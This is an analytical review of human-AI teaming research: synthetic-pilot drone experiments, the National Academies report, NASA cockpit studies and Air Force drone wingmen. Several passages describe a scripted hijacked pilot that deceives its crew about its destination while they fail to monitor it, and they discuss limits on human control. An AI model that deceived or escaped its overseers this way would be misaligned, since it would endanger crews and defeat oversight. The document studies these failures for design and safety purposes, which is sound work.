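The navigator and photographer answered questions about trust at the end of each session. McNeese and colleagues report that average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. (The article is inconsistent about which end of the scale means strong agreement, but its interpretation makes sense only if it is 5.) The overall change between sessions was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). When Demir and colleagues combined related questions into two scores, trust in the pilot also fell (p = 0.033), while people's willingness to rely on each other did not change noticeably.

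The failures are a plausible cause, but no crew had a reliable pilot for comparison. People might also have become less impressed with the pilot's awkward chat after seven more hours with it.

Participants wanted a good way to monitor the synthetic pilot more than they wanted one for their human teammate (average agreement was 4.18 and 3.30). They were also less comfortable giving the pilot a critical task that they couldn't monitor (2.67, compared with 3.63 for the human teammate). Yet most crews failed to stop the hijacked aircraft. They may have lacked the time, or a convenient way, to monitor the pilot.

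McNeese and colleagues also conclude that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*. The evidence in the earlier article is thin. Overall trust did not differ significantly among high-, medium- and low-performing crews (p = 0.72). The groups differed on only one question about the pilot, which asked whether people would tell it about their own mistakes. Low-performing crews averaged 3.31, medium 4.35 and high 3.79, and the difference between the high and low groups was not significant. Crews also saw their scores after every mission, so poor results could have reduced trust, rather than low trust causing poor results.

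Demir and colleagues found that crews with moderate trust in the pilot recovered best from its failures. This makes sense, since people with too little trust may give up on the pilot and people with too much may miss its mistakes. But their model explained only 12% of the variation in recovery, and they again counted each crew twice per session. If the relationship were equally strong with each crew counted once, the p value would be about 0.3.

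### Volunteering information to a pilot people don't trust

People might also show trust through their actions, such as sending a teammate information before being asked. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues tested this idea in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task Environment*, using data from 30 crews that each flew one mission without failures and then four with failures. The pilot was again an experimenter, who never volunteered information to teammates.

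After the failures began, navigators volunteered more information to the pilot, and photographers probably did too (p = 0.06). Trust in the pilot fell over the same period. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that volunteering information was associated with trust between the two people but not with their trust in the agent.

The conclusion about the two people is doubtful because the article contradicts itself. Its results section reports that navigators trusted photographers less after the failures, but its discussion describes trust between human teammates as tending to increase. The finding about the agent is easier to explain, because the pilot couldn't fly to a target without the navigator's information, so the navigator had to send it whether or not the pilot seemed trustworthy. A designer who measured trust in such an agent by counting volunteered messages could easily misjudge it.

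The result also complicates Cooke's explanation of the crews that flew with the real agent, which is that people stop volunteering information when the pilot volunteers none. These people volunteered more over time, even though the pilot never reciprocated. Its passivity alone was evidently not enough to stop them, though practice and the need to work around failures may have outweighed its example.

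### Talking to the pilot as a person or a thing

Researchers have also studied trust through the words people use. People might treat the pilot as a person by thanking it or calling it "he", or as an object by calling it "the program". An analysis published in 2026 counted both kinds of language in the chat of 44 participants who flew with a supposedly synthetic pilot, and compared the counts with questionnaires and team performance.

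Talking to the pilot as if it were a person, for example by typing "thank you", was not correlated with trusting it or seeing it as humanlike. Over time, the navigator and photographer became more alike in their use of such language and in their trust in the pilot. The researchers suggest that people talk to machines this way because it makes communication easier. It may also just be a habit from other chats.

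Language that treated the pilot as an object was more informative, because people who used more of it tended to see the pilot as less trustworthy and less humanlike. Tracking such language could help monitor trust without interrupting a mission, but a correlation across participants doesn't show that software could detect a change in one person's trust as it happened. Neither kind of language was related to team performance.

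High-performing crews in the third experiment did not need to think of the pilot as a person either. McNeese and colleagues report that, between sessions, these crews agreed less that chatting with the pilot felt like talking to a real person (from 2.76 to 2.34) and enjoyed working with it less (from 3.19 to 2.55).

### Practice in coordination or a warning about the agent

Johnson and colleagues designed two kinds of training after comparing the three most effective and three least effective crews in the third experiment. Equipment failures seemed to require timely exchange of information, while agent failures required people to recognize the problem without giving up on the pilot. The researchers therefore expected coordination practice to help with equipment failures and a warning about the agent's limits to help with agent failures.

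The researchers assigned ten crews to each of the two kinds of training and ten to a control group. All 30 crews studied slides, flew a practice mission and then flew five scored missions with an experimenter as the pilot.

In the coordination group, the slides explained what information each member had and encouraged people to share it. During the practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds instead of the usual 60 before sending or requesting information about a target. It went back to the ordinary script for the scored missions.

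The slides for the warning group described the agent as still in development and prone to malfunctions, and advised people to be persistent. In their practice mission, the pilot responded slowly, and an experimenter told them to resend the message because the agent might be malfunctioning.

| Outcome | Coordination training compared with control | Warning compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Information pushed per request | Higher (p = 0.030) | No clear difference (p = 0.52) |
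| Target processing efficiency | Higher (p = 0.007) | No clear difference (p = 0.17) |
| Agent failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No clear improvement |
| Equipment failures overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | No clear difference (p = 0.16) | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Both predictions about failures were wrong. Coordination training helped crews handle agent failures but not equipment failures, and the warning helped with neither. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the coordination group had practiced only the normal sequence of messages. This made people quicker to send information to a confused pilot but gave them no practice in rerouting messages when the usual route failed. Training that deliberately disrupts a crew's routine has helped all-human crews with similar problems, so adding it would be sensible.

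The improvement at targets is less certain than its p value suggests, because the analysis treated hundreds of targets as separate observations although only ten crews received each kind of training. If comparing whole crews had given the same test statistic, the p value for the overall effect of training would have been 0.057 instead of 0.041. The statistic might also have been smaller, which would have raised the p value further. The analysis of communication doesn't have this problem.

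The agent failures in this experiment were two kinds of misunderstanding and one hijacking. Johnson and colleagues analyze all three together, so the result doesn't show whether coordination training helps people notice when the pilot gives false reports. Sending accurate information quickly should help a confused pilot, but a crew could do this while a hijacked pilot flew the aircraft into enemy territory.

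Johnson and colleagues attribute the better communication to entrainment, meaning that people picked up the pilot's habit of exchanging information early. The effect lasted after the pilot returned to its ordinary script, which suggests that crews can keep a good habit without constant prompting. But the slides for this group also included instructions to share information. Comparing crews that received only the slides with crews that received only the faster pilot would show whether the pilot's example mattered.

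The warning kept trust from falling on the single statement "I trusted the pilot", but a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no significant effect. Johnson and colleagues interpret the higher trust as better calibrated, meaning closer to the pilot's actual reliability. Their evidence shows only that the warned crews trusted the pilot more than the others did after it had failed the same number of times. To show better calibration, they would need to compare trust with the pilot's reliability, for example by asking crew members to predict which messages it would misunderstand.

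Trust may also have mattered little here because people could not fly the aircraft themselves. Even a navigator who distrusted the pilot had to keep sending it information or give up on the target. Accurate trust would be more useful to a crew that could take over the controls or assign the flight to another pilot.

### When a person imitates a broken agent

An experimenter played the pilot so that the researchers could cause the same failures at the same points for every crew. Johnson and colleagues note that a working agent would be a poor choice for this because its developers would not want it to fail in these ways. Researchers also could not repeat the four unplanned failures that Gorman and colleagues analyzed.

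A scripted failure, however, has a known solution. In Johnson's experiment, the confused pilot eventually understood if people kept sending accurate information. A real program with fixed rules may misread the same sentence every time, so people would need to reword it instead of repeating it. If the program has crashed, neither will help. People trained to persist could therefore waste time with a real agent unless they also learn when to try something else.

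An experimenter who pretends not to understand the conversation also still understands it, and so can easily keep the failure consistent and end it at the right moment. Real software might understand the correction but apply it to the wrong target, or recover and then fail again a minute later. People who had learned to recognize only the scripted failures might not know how to interpret these failures.

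The imitated attack has a similar limitation. The experimenter could fly to one place and plausibly claim to be going to another, but the original agent composed its messages from templates and might not have been able to sustain the deception. If an attacker had controlled only the agent's navigation, the agent could have kept reporting its true destination, and the crew would have been much more likely to detect the attack.

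## The 2021 National Academies report and the dispute over the word teammate

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, reviewed what researchers knew about human-AI teams in 2021 and what they still needed to find out. Its report, *Human-AI Teaming*, includes understanding and timely control among its conditions for a successful team. The crews that had earlier failed to stop a hijacked pilot had no flight controls of their own and little warning of where it was going. The report also defends the word "teammate" against critics who think it leads to bad machines and confused users.

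### A fast study for the Air Force

The request came from the 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which had built the synthetic pilot. According to the National Academies, the laboratory was concerned that existing research might not be good enough to guide the design of systems in which people work with AI. It was planning for "multi-domain operations", in which forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks act together.

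Eleven specialists, led by the human factors engineer Mica Endsley, began work in May 2021 with nine months to finish. They reviewed published research, held a two-day online workshop in July and met online to agree on their conclusions, but ran no experiments. The group included Nancy Cooke and Nathan McNeese, who had worked on the drone experiments. The National Academies released uncorrected proofs in 2021 and the final edition is dated 2022, so authors cite the report under either year.

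### Four conditions for a better team

The committee thought AI could not work alone in most unfamiliar situations. AI systems of the time tended to fail outside the conditions covered by their programming or training data, and they could contain hidden biases. People would therefore have to manage them.

But decades of research had shown that people are poor at managing automation. They misunderstand what it is doing, pay less attention when it works well, notice problems late and lose the skills they need to take over. They are also more likely to make an error if the machine has recommended it, so they aren't an independent check on its advice. The committee expected these problems to continue even with more capable AI.

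Its central judgment, as the National Academies summarize it, is that a human-AI team will not outperform people or AI working alone unless people can do four things:

1. Understand and predict the AI's behavior.
2. Trust the AI to an appropriate degree.
3. Make accurate decisions using its input.
4. Exert control over it in time.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the committee presents them as its own judgment rather than as an experimental result. Research with the emergency-response game NeoCITIES partly tests them. Mixed teams, whose agents could not chat, outscored the all-human teams but not the all-agent teams.

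That result is consistent with the committee's judgment, but a simpler explanation is that the people slowed down very fast agents. If so, better understanding or control might not have closed the gap. Where AI is better at every part of a task, the reason for keeping people on the team must be something other than the score, such as responsibility for the outcome.

### Fifty-seven research objectives

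The committee set out 57 research objectives under nine subjects. The last subject is human-systems integration, which means designing and testing technology together with the people and organizations that will use it.

| Subject | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Team effectiveness | 4 | Measure how often AI falls short of expectations |
| Team processes | 2 | Explore AI as a team's coordinator |
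| Situation awareness | 7 | Make AI aware of its human teammates |
| Transparency and explainability | 9 | Explain what a system has learned and how it has changed |
| Interaction | 9 | Support people when the AI's level of autonomy changes |
| Trust | 6 | Model how trust changes over time |
| Human and AI bias | 5 | Study biases that come from small data sets |
| Training | 6 | Give people realistic expectations of AI teammates |
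| Human-systems integration | 9 | Test AI systems that keep changing |

The National Academies also group the objectives into near term (1–5 years), middle term (6–10 years) and far term (11–15 years), with the most accessible and basic needs first. The committee did not fully rank the objectives because it considered all of them important, so sponsors with limited budgets must make the hardest choices themselves. The near-term period is almost over, as the report was first released five years ago.

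Two of the objectives include measures that are easy to apply to a drone crew. One divides the time an AI system needs to resolve an uncertainty by the time available. Suppose an aircraft is 90 seconds from a target and needs 60 seconds to climb, so the pilot has 30 seconds to find out what altitude the photographer wants. If asking and getting an answer takes 24 seconds, the ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The committee wants a ratio much lower than 1. Asking a minute earlier would reduce it to 24 ÷ 90, or 0.27.

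The other measure is the over-promise rate, the share of relevant situations in which an AI system does not meet expectations. If a crew expects its pilot to understand all of 50 messages and the pilot misreads ten, the rate is 20%. If the crew had known not to expect the pilot to understand abbreviations, and eight of the misread messages contained them, only two failures would count and the rate would be 4%.

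The pilot is no better in the second case. The committee intends this, since people can trust a watch that only tells the time. But an agent can also have a low over-promise rate because people expect little of it, so the measure is useful only alongside a measure of what the agent achieves.

### Seven gaps in teamwork research

The National Academies chapter on team processes lists seven gaps:

1. Researchers don't know whether models of human teams, or of teams of people and animals, suit teams of people and AI.
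2. Most research covers teams that work together briefly, in one place and with a fixed structure. Less is known about long-lasting, scattered teams that have to adapt.
3. Very little is known about how to assemble such teams, including how to divide the work, manage members' dependence on each other and provide enough backup.
4. Knowledge of how to keep goals aligned in such teams is limited.
5. Researchers have done little to develop a language for people and AI that could replace natural language.
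6. It isn't clear how AI can learn to coordinate across complex teams, which people also find difficult.
7. Researchers need to understand the limits of an AI teammate that can predict people's behavior but can't infer their beliefs and intentions.

Three of the gaps reflect the sponsor's plans. A military operation may involve many teams over weeks. Experiments with a laboratory drone crew can't show what happens when half the crew changes overnight or two commanders want the same aircraft in different places.

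### What the committee took from the drone experiments

The first of two lessons the committee drew from the experiment with the synthetic pilot was that an agent can communicate with people but fail to coordinate with them. Like Cooke, the committee attributes this failure to the pilot not anticipating its teammates' needs and to the teammates picking up its habits. It presents this explanation as more certain than it is, since the crews' message counts don't fit it well.

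The second lesson misdescribes the experiment. The pilot who modeled good coordination and subtly coached the rest of the crew was a trained experimenter. The committee writes that a synthetic teammate could do this. It may have seen the experimenter as a stand-in for an ideal agent, but the difference matters because one of its 57 objectives, on AI as a coordinator or "human resource manager" for teams, builds on cases in which AI supposedly guided a team successfully. The experiment did not test an AI coordinator, although one may well work, especially since the experimenter followed a script.

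The committee wrote that to work with people as closely as basketball players work with each other, an AI system would need a very deep model of its teammates, including how they vary from day to day. It called this "likely an optimistic goal".

### The case against the word

Researchers had studied computers as teammates long before the report. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon ran an experiment with 56 people and found that those who were told they depended on a computer came to see themselves as a team with it. But people can be willing to team up with a machine that isn't a good teammate. In 2007, Victoria Groom and Nass, who had become a critic of the idea, argued that calling robots teammates implies that they can fill a human role, so people will inevitably react badly when they don't.

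Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, presented his own version of this argument to the committee at its July workshop. He rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control. His slides, *Human-Centered AI* (2021), recommend other metaphors: "supertools" such as navigation software, "tele-bots" such as surgical robots, and "active appliances" such as pacemakers. All of these can be highly automated while a person remains in control.

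*Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, gives three reasons for keeping computers and people in separate categories. Computers can't be legally or morally responsible. Designers who try to imitate a person may neglect abilities that computers have and people lack, such as searching huge databases. And people are the source of creativity.

The strongest argument is the one about design. Shneiderman describes a rescue robot whose designers wanted it to send its operator text messages describing what it was "seeing", when a photograph or video would have conveyed more in less time. The drone task has a similar weakness, because crew members spend much of their time typing facts, such as speed limits, that software could put on everyone's screen. In NeoCITIES, which has a shared display, silent agents still raised the score.

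Even with better displays, teammates would still have some reasons to communicate. The photographer has to decide on a preferred altitude, and no instrument can show it before then. The photographer could enter it on a shared screen instead of typing a message, but the pilot would still depend on getting it in time.

In an essay also called *Human-Centered AI* (2021), Shneiderman rejected the idea that machines could exceed or replace any meaningful notion of human intelligence or creativity. His claim about creativity is less convincing now that AI systems produce original research. But his case against treating machines as teammates doesn't depend on it, since even a brilliant machine might be more useful as a tool than as a colleague.

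Shneiderman has no objection to users calling their computers teammates. His complaint is about designers who take the word as a guide.

### The committee's reply

The National Academies report devotes a section to the question "Should humans team with AI?" The committee accepts that Shneiderman's arguments have merit and that the AI of the time fell well short of a good teammate, but it sees that shortfall as a reason to specify what a good teammate does and build toward it. The two sides also read *Ten Challenges*, the 2004 list of requirements for automated team players, differently. Shneiderman emphasizes its warnings about technology that disrupts coordination, while the committee's approach is closer to the paper's other purpose, stimulating research.

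The committee held that a team requires interdependence among its members. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but these are not team members, because they have no interdependent abilities or shared understanding. Soldiers who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. An AI system qualifies as a team member if it has a role, depends on others and has some autonomy in carrying out its work.

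This definition is useful in practice because it directs attention to the places where one member's work affects another's. A designer who thinks only about the pilot's job may build an agent that flies well but never asks about the camera. The committee also argues that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable, which is plausible for an agent whose decisions other people have to work around.

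But the committee never precisely defines interdependence. Quandt (2023) points out in *'Human-AI Teaming' – Review of the National Academies of Science Report* that a person could sit at a station and follow instructions without knowing that anyone else was involved. That person would have a role and contribute to the goal but would not be part of a team. Quandt concludes that the report lacks a theory of what a team needs beyond ordinary interaction between people and AI.

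The criticism is fair, but Quandt's own standard is too high. It requires an AI teammate to be aware of its task, aware that its partner is aware of theirs, aware that the partner is aware of this, and so on without end. A search dog probably does none of this, and few people get beyond the first steps during a busy mission. For the drone task, it would be enough to ask whether each member's choices change what the others should do next, and whether each member can adjust to the others' choices.

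### Working dogs as a model

The committee answers the objection that "teammate" implies a human being mainly by pointing out that armed forces already work with animals. A dog can have a role and act on its own without being its handler's equal or doing the job as a person would. The committee therefore thinks a human-animal team may be a better model for AI than an all-human team. It agrees with Shneiderman that giving AI humanlike features is misleading.

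Its example is the response to the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, where search dogs and drones worked alongside military and local police personnel. Nobody needed the dogs or drones to search as a person would. The drones are a weak example of teammates, however, because people had to process their data by hand after each flight, which makes them closer to Shneiderman's tele-bots.

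The comparison with dogs shows that a teammate need not be human, but it doesn't show that software can be one. Dogs and handlers train together and learn to read each other's signals. A dog's abilities also change slowly, whereas an update can change an AI system overnight. A language model's fluent English can easily lead people to expect it to understand a mission briefing, which nobody expects of a dog. In the first gap it lists, the committee concedes that the animal model may not suit AI.

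The synthetic pilot fits the model especially badly because its developers wanted a humanlike substitute for a missing crew member. The committee allows such substitutes as rare exceptions to its advice that AI should not copy people. Although the pilot is the field's best-documented synthetic teammate, its results therefore provide little evidence about an agent designed to complement people, as a dog does.

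### Responsibility and control

Both sides agree that people are legally and morally responsible for what a machine does. Calling a dog or a software agent a teammate doesn't make it liable. But the word could influence whom people blame after an accident. In one air traffic experiment, players blamed software agents for failures. Shneiderman notes that the US Air Force began calling its drones "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" to make clear who was responsible for them.

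On control, the committee replies that a team can have any chain of command. This is logically sound, since a captain and copilot are a team even though the captain is in command. The committee wants people to have authority over AI in general, partly for ethical reasons and partly because people work better when they are engaged.

In practice, however, giving an agent a role of its own takes some control away from everyone else. The report cites a NATO working group's five requirements for meaningful human control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behavior, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The navigator and photographer could affect the drone's flight only through the pilot, so a higher rank would not have helped them against a hijacked pilot.

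Shneiderman is right that the team model can hide a loss of control, though a designer can prevent this by giving people a way to take over. A supertool could have the same problem if its controls were too slow or its displays too confusing. Meeting the four conditions in the committee's central judgment guards against this problem better than calling the system a "teammate" or a "supertool" does.

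### Later critics and defenders

Bruni and colleagues, who are practitioners, call the debate "quite sterile" because it leaves out the realities of building such systems, and suggest thinking of the machine as a "sidekick". Sellen and Horvitz, at Microsoft, prefer "co-pilot", meaning a machine that is more than a tool but works under human guidance. Both terms make the person's seniority clearer than "teammate" does, but designers would still have to decide what the machine may do without a person's approval.

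*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, defends the team model by using it. It follows a team through four phases: forming the team, developing its tasks and roles, developing the team itself, and improving it. This is a good argument that the metaphor is useful to researchers, because nothing about a tool corresponds to a new member learning when to back up a colleague. In 2026, Lou and colleagues also kept team theory, with reservations, for agents that choose their own plans.

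Recent design advice often supports Shneiderman's priorities without endorsing or rejecting the word "teammate". Cohoon (2026) recommends stop buttons, adjustable limits and ways to undo what an AI agent has done. These controls suit software agents that edit documents or code, but they are harder to apply to an aircraft, which takes time to return to a target it has left.

Flathmann and colleagues' experiment on labels gives the critics some support, since the word "teammate" raised people's trust in a language model even though the model was no more reliable. A good follow-up would measure the committee's over-promise rate. If people who worked with software called a "teammate" reported more unmet expectations than people who worked with the same software called a "tool", Groom and Nass's prediction would be right.

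Testing Shneiderman's warning to designers would require a different experiment. Two groups of engineers could build an agent for the drone task, one starting from research on teamwork and the other from Shneiderman's principles for supertools. Researchers would then compare how crews performed with each agent, without telling the crews which group had built it. No one appears to have done this. Until someone does, it makes sense to use the idea of a team to work out how jobs depend on each other, and to give the finished agent a name that doesn't exaggerate what it can do.

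### The Navy chooses five priorities

The report's influence soon went beyond the Air Force. Endsley cited it in comments on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft framework for managing AI risks. The Navy found the report's 57 objectives too many to pursue, so it convened 23 experts at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific to narrow them down. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* (Wong, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) reports the five priorities the experts chose.

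| Time frame | Priority |
|---|---|
| Near term | Measures of how effective a human-AI team is |
| Near term | Testbeds for experiments with such teams |
| Middle term | Better ways for people and AI to share tasks |
| Far term | AI that is aware of its human teammates |
| Far term | Development teams that combine several disciplines |

Starting with measures and testbeds is sensible because researchers need both to tell whether anything else works. Leaving mixed development teams until last makes less sense. Workshop participants expected organizational difficulties, but psychologists and engineers don't need new technology to work together, and their combined knowledge would be most useful while the measures and testbeds are still being developed.

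Wong and colleagues also describe a case in which service members received a poorly tested AI prototype and immediately distrusted it. Their use of it had not recovered after two weeks and several software patches. The over-promise rate is meant to reveal this kind of damage. The case also suggests that whether a system is called a "tool" or a "teammate" matters less than whether it works on the first day.

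### What AI progress has changed

The report appeared about a year before ChatGPT, and its remarks on language are now its most outdated part. The committee called natural language a continuing challenge for human-AI teaming. Language models now handle ordinary typed English, including the misspellings and abbreviations that confused the synthetic pilot. Speech can still be difficult, as the developers of Singapore's air traffic training system found.

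A second reason for proposing a special human-AI language is that natural language is ambiguous, and this reason still applies as language models improve. Military crews use short codes with each other even though they all speak English. A fixed vocabulary could still be useful when a person has only a few seconds to read a message.

The committee also wrote that AI based on machine learning could not predict future events, simulate the effects of an action or reflect on past actions. It thought future generations of AI were "highly unlikely" to handle unstructured problems quickly enough for military missions. This is no longer true of AI in general. Language-model agents can plan long tasks, anticipate the results of their actions and try something else when an approach fails. That does not establish how reliably they would do so while an enemy was trying to deceive them.

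This progress weakens one of the committee's reasons for keeping people on the team, that AI could not cope with novelty. It doesn't weaken the evidence that people monitor automation poorly. If anything, that problem grows as AI does more of the work, because people get less practice and see fewer errors to keep them alert. The case for human authority now has to rely more on responsibility and less on AI's limitations.

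Many of the committee's objectives remain unmet. The committee wanted AI that would answer questions and also offer relevant information without being asked. Language models are good at answering questions, but researchers have not settled when a model should offer information unasked. The committee also asked for computer models that could predict how a proposed team would perform, including when something unexpected happened. The studies of drone crews' coordination describe what crews did, but designers can't yet use them to determine which mix of people and agents would perform best.

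Research on long-lasting teams has also made limited progress. In 2025, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* found that studies were still fragmented, often covered only one phase of a team's life and overlooked the need to adapt. Wong and colleagues report a lack of open, easily configured testbeds. They also report a common complaint that the field has too many surveys of college students and too few studies of how experts behave.

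## Agents in cockpits and drone wingmen

Studies of students leave out experts such as airline and fighter pilots, who have begun to work with agents. In civil aviation, researchers have asked whether software and people on the ground could take over some of a second pilot's work. The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets to fly as wingmen to its fighters. People in both kinds of program call this "teaming", but in most of what they have shown publicly, a person gives instructions and the software carries them out.

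### NASA's three tenets

NASA took up human-autonomy teaming partly to study airliners with fewer than two pilots at the controls. In one concept, an operator on the ground follows many flights and gives one of them full attention when its pilot needs help. Software would have to support both the pilot and the operator. In *Why Human-Autonomy Teaming?*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues proposed three tenets for designing it:

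1. Communication runs both ways, so that the person and the software can each raise goals, plans and relevant facts.
2. The software is transparent about why it recommends something.
3. The operator directs the division of work, for instance by calling a "play", a named routine that assigns each step to the person or the software.

Suppose a passenger falls ill and the software has to recommend an airport. Airport A scores 9 for weather and 4 for nearby medical care, while airport B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, A averages 6.5 and B averages 6, so the software recommends A. An operator who can see those scores may decide that medical care should count double, which puts B ahead with an average of 6.3 to A's 5.7. If the software had shown only the name of airport A, the operator would have had to accept the advice or start again.

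This exchange resembles the negotiation between the pilot and photographer in the drone task, because each side contributes something the other lacks. Under the third tenet, the person still decides who does what, as a captain does, but a good copilot also notices work that hasn't been assigned.

### What the simulators showed

Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested the tenets in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. Participants monitored flights from a ground station, with the teaming features on in one condition and off in the other. They preferred the station with the features and said that it reduced their workload and kept them well enough informed. These opinions don't establish that participants chose better airports, or chose them sooner, with the extra tools.

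In *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, Bailey, Kramer and colleagues describe a separate simulator study by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration of what happens when a pilot is missing. Airline pilots flew normal flights and dealt with system failures in a realistic moving simulator with the cockpit equipment of the time. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and their ratings of safety and performance were significantly worse. Even so, the pilots overcame the failures in every crew arrangement.

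That last result is weak evidence of safety. If pilots handled 100 simulated failures without an accident, the true accident rate per failure could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), far more than airlines could accept. The experiment does give designers a baseline, because it measured the extra load on a pilot with neither a second pilot nor an agent to help. To find out how much of that load an agent could remove, researchers would need to give lone pilots the same failures with the agent on board.

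### Why regulators still want two pilots

European manufacturers had hoped to start with a smaller change, in which one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies. In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported that researchers it sponsored could not sufficiently show that this would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Their concerns included a pilot becoming incapacitated while alone, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. EASA turned to "smart cockpit" technology that could first make two-pilot flights safer. US rules require airliners to have at least two pilots.

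Software could detect that a pilot had stopped responding and keep the aircraft level, but cross-checking is harder for an agent because the second pilot has to know what the first intends, notice when an action doesn't fit and choose a moment to say so. An agent that raised every discrepancy would be a nuisance, but one that waited for questions, as the synthetic pilot did, would be of little use to a pilot who hadn't noticed the mistake.

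Starting with two pilots therefore also makes sense for research. An agent can practice cross-checking while a person is still there to catch what it misses, and the airline can count how often the agent was right.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will carry weapons or sensors alongside crewed fighters, at a lower cost than another crewed aircraft. According to the UK Defence Journal, the service chose General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A for the program's first increment in April 2024. The software that flies the missions comes from other companies. In a statement quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), Shield AI said that its Hivemind software "assumes the role of a human pilot or operator" and can route the aircraft around no-fly zones, a description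 that matches the definition of a synthetic teammate.

A human wingman flies the aircraft, watches the leader, warns of threats the leader hasn't seen and reports when fuel or weapons run low, so an agent that can only fly the aircraft cannot replace one. TacAir-Soar's pilots communicated with people only in simulation, whereas the newer programs have to do so with real aircraft, radios and cockpits.

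### What the fighter pilots commanded

The first flights used the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, as a substitute. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) reports that an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct one in flight on October 21, 2025. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the drone's task as a mock mission.

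A later exercise, which Military Times (2026) covered in February, went further. The fighter pilot could tell the MQ-20 to maneuver, change its waypoints, patrol an area and engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*. These commands vary widely in how much they leave to the software. A new waypoint tells the drone where to go, while an order to patrol an area lets it decide when to turn and perhaps how to respond to an approaching aircraft.

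In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both new drone designs without controlling them. A pilot first controlled one from a fighter in early October. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's account, in which the F-22 pilot was an airborne "quarterback" who gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. The drone's software carried out these directives through what the service called dynamic flight maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot's role in the same way.

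| Flight | What the fighter pilot sent | What the drone did | What it reported back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-20, October 2025 | Control directions from a tablet | Flew a mock mission | Nothing described |
| MQ-20, reported February 2026 | Maneuvers, waypoints, patrol and engagement tasks | Acted on the commands | Messages with unspecified contents |
| YFQ-44A, October 2026 | "High-level tactical directives" | Maneuvers and simulated combat tasks | Nothing described |

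The last column matters most for deciding whether these were teams, and it is nearly empty. General Atomics says the MQ-20 and the F-22 exchanged messages, but that could describe a drone that automatically sends its position every second or one that warns the pilot of a threat.

It is also only partly clear how the person and the software divided decisions in the YFQ-44A flight. The person chose the tactical task, and the software chose at least some of the movements needed to carry it out. Nobody appears to have said publicly whether the software could pick among targets, change the order of its tasks or decline a directive.

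### Information, negotiation and feedback

The F-22 pilot's directives correspond to the information step in the drone task. The public accounts don't describe feedback or anything like negotiation, though some kind of feedback probably followed, since a pilot needs to know whether a task is finished.

A hypothetical mission shows why this step is important. The F-22 pilot tells the drone to patrol a point 60 nautical miles away for 30 minutes. At 480 knots, the trip takes seven and a half minutes each way, so a drone with 35 minutes of usable fuel can patrol for only 20. Software that just follows orders might send the drone anyway and bring it back ten minutes early. A better design would reject the order as impossible. A teammate would report the 20-minute limit at once and offer to start later or patrol somewhere closer, because the pilot might be counting on the last ten minutes more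 than the first.

None of this would give the drone authority over the pilot, which the National Academies committee did not think a teammate needed. The difference is whether what the drone knows can change the plan before the plan fails.

On the public evidence, the October flight was high-level supervisory control, in which the pilot set the goals and the software pursued them. The software did more than an autopilot does, and it may meet the looser standard of an agent that holds a role and acts without step-by-step direction. But the flight has not shown the two-way teamwork that the drone researchers measure or that NASA's first tenet requires. A published account of the YFQ-44A questioning a directive or volunteering a warning would be strong evidence of such teamwork.

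The word "teaming" in official announcements doesn't establish whether a drone is a teammate. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* used "human-machine teaming" for a plan to fly an Australian-developed drone "in concert with" crewed fighters. Aircraft can fly in concert by following the same plan, just as the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A flew beside fighters that had no control over them.

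### Drones that coordinate with each other

On October 26, 2026, Hivemind flew several Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft also carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Both tasks require the drones to coordinate with each other, which is closer to Tambe's companies of helicopter agents than to a crew that includes people.

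Formation software could still make a pilot's job easier by letting the pilot direct a group of four drones with one instruction instead of four. That benefit disappears if the pilot has to approve each drone's decisions separately. If three drones each request approval every 30 seconds, and each request takes five seconds to read and answer, the pilot spends half the time on approvals while flying a fighter. Letting the drones act unless the pilot objects would save the time needed to answer, but the pilot would still have to read each message to know when to object.

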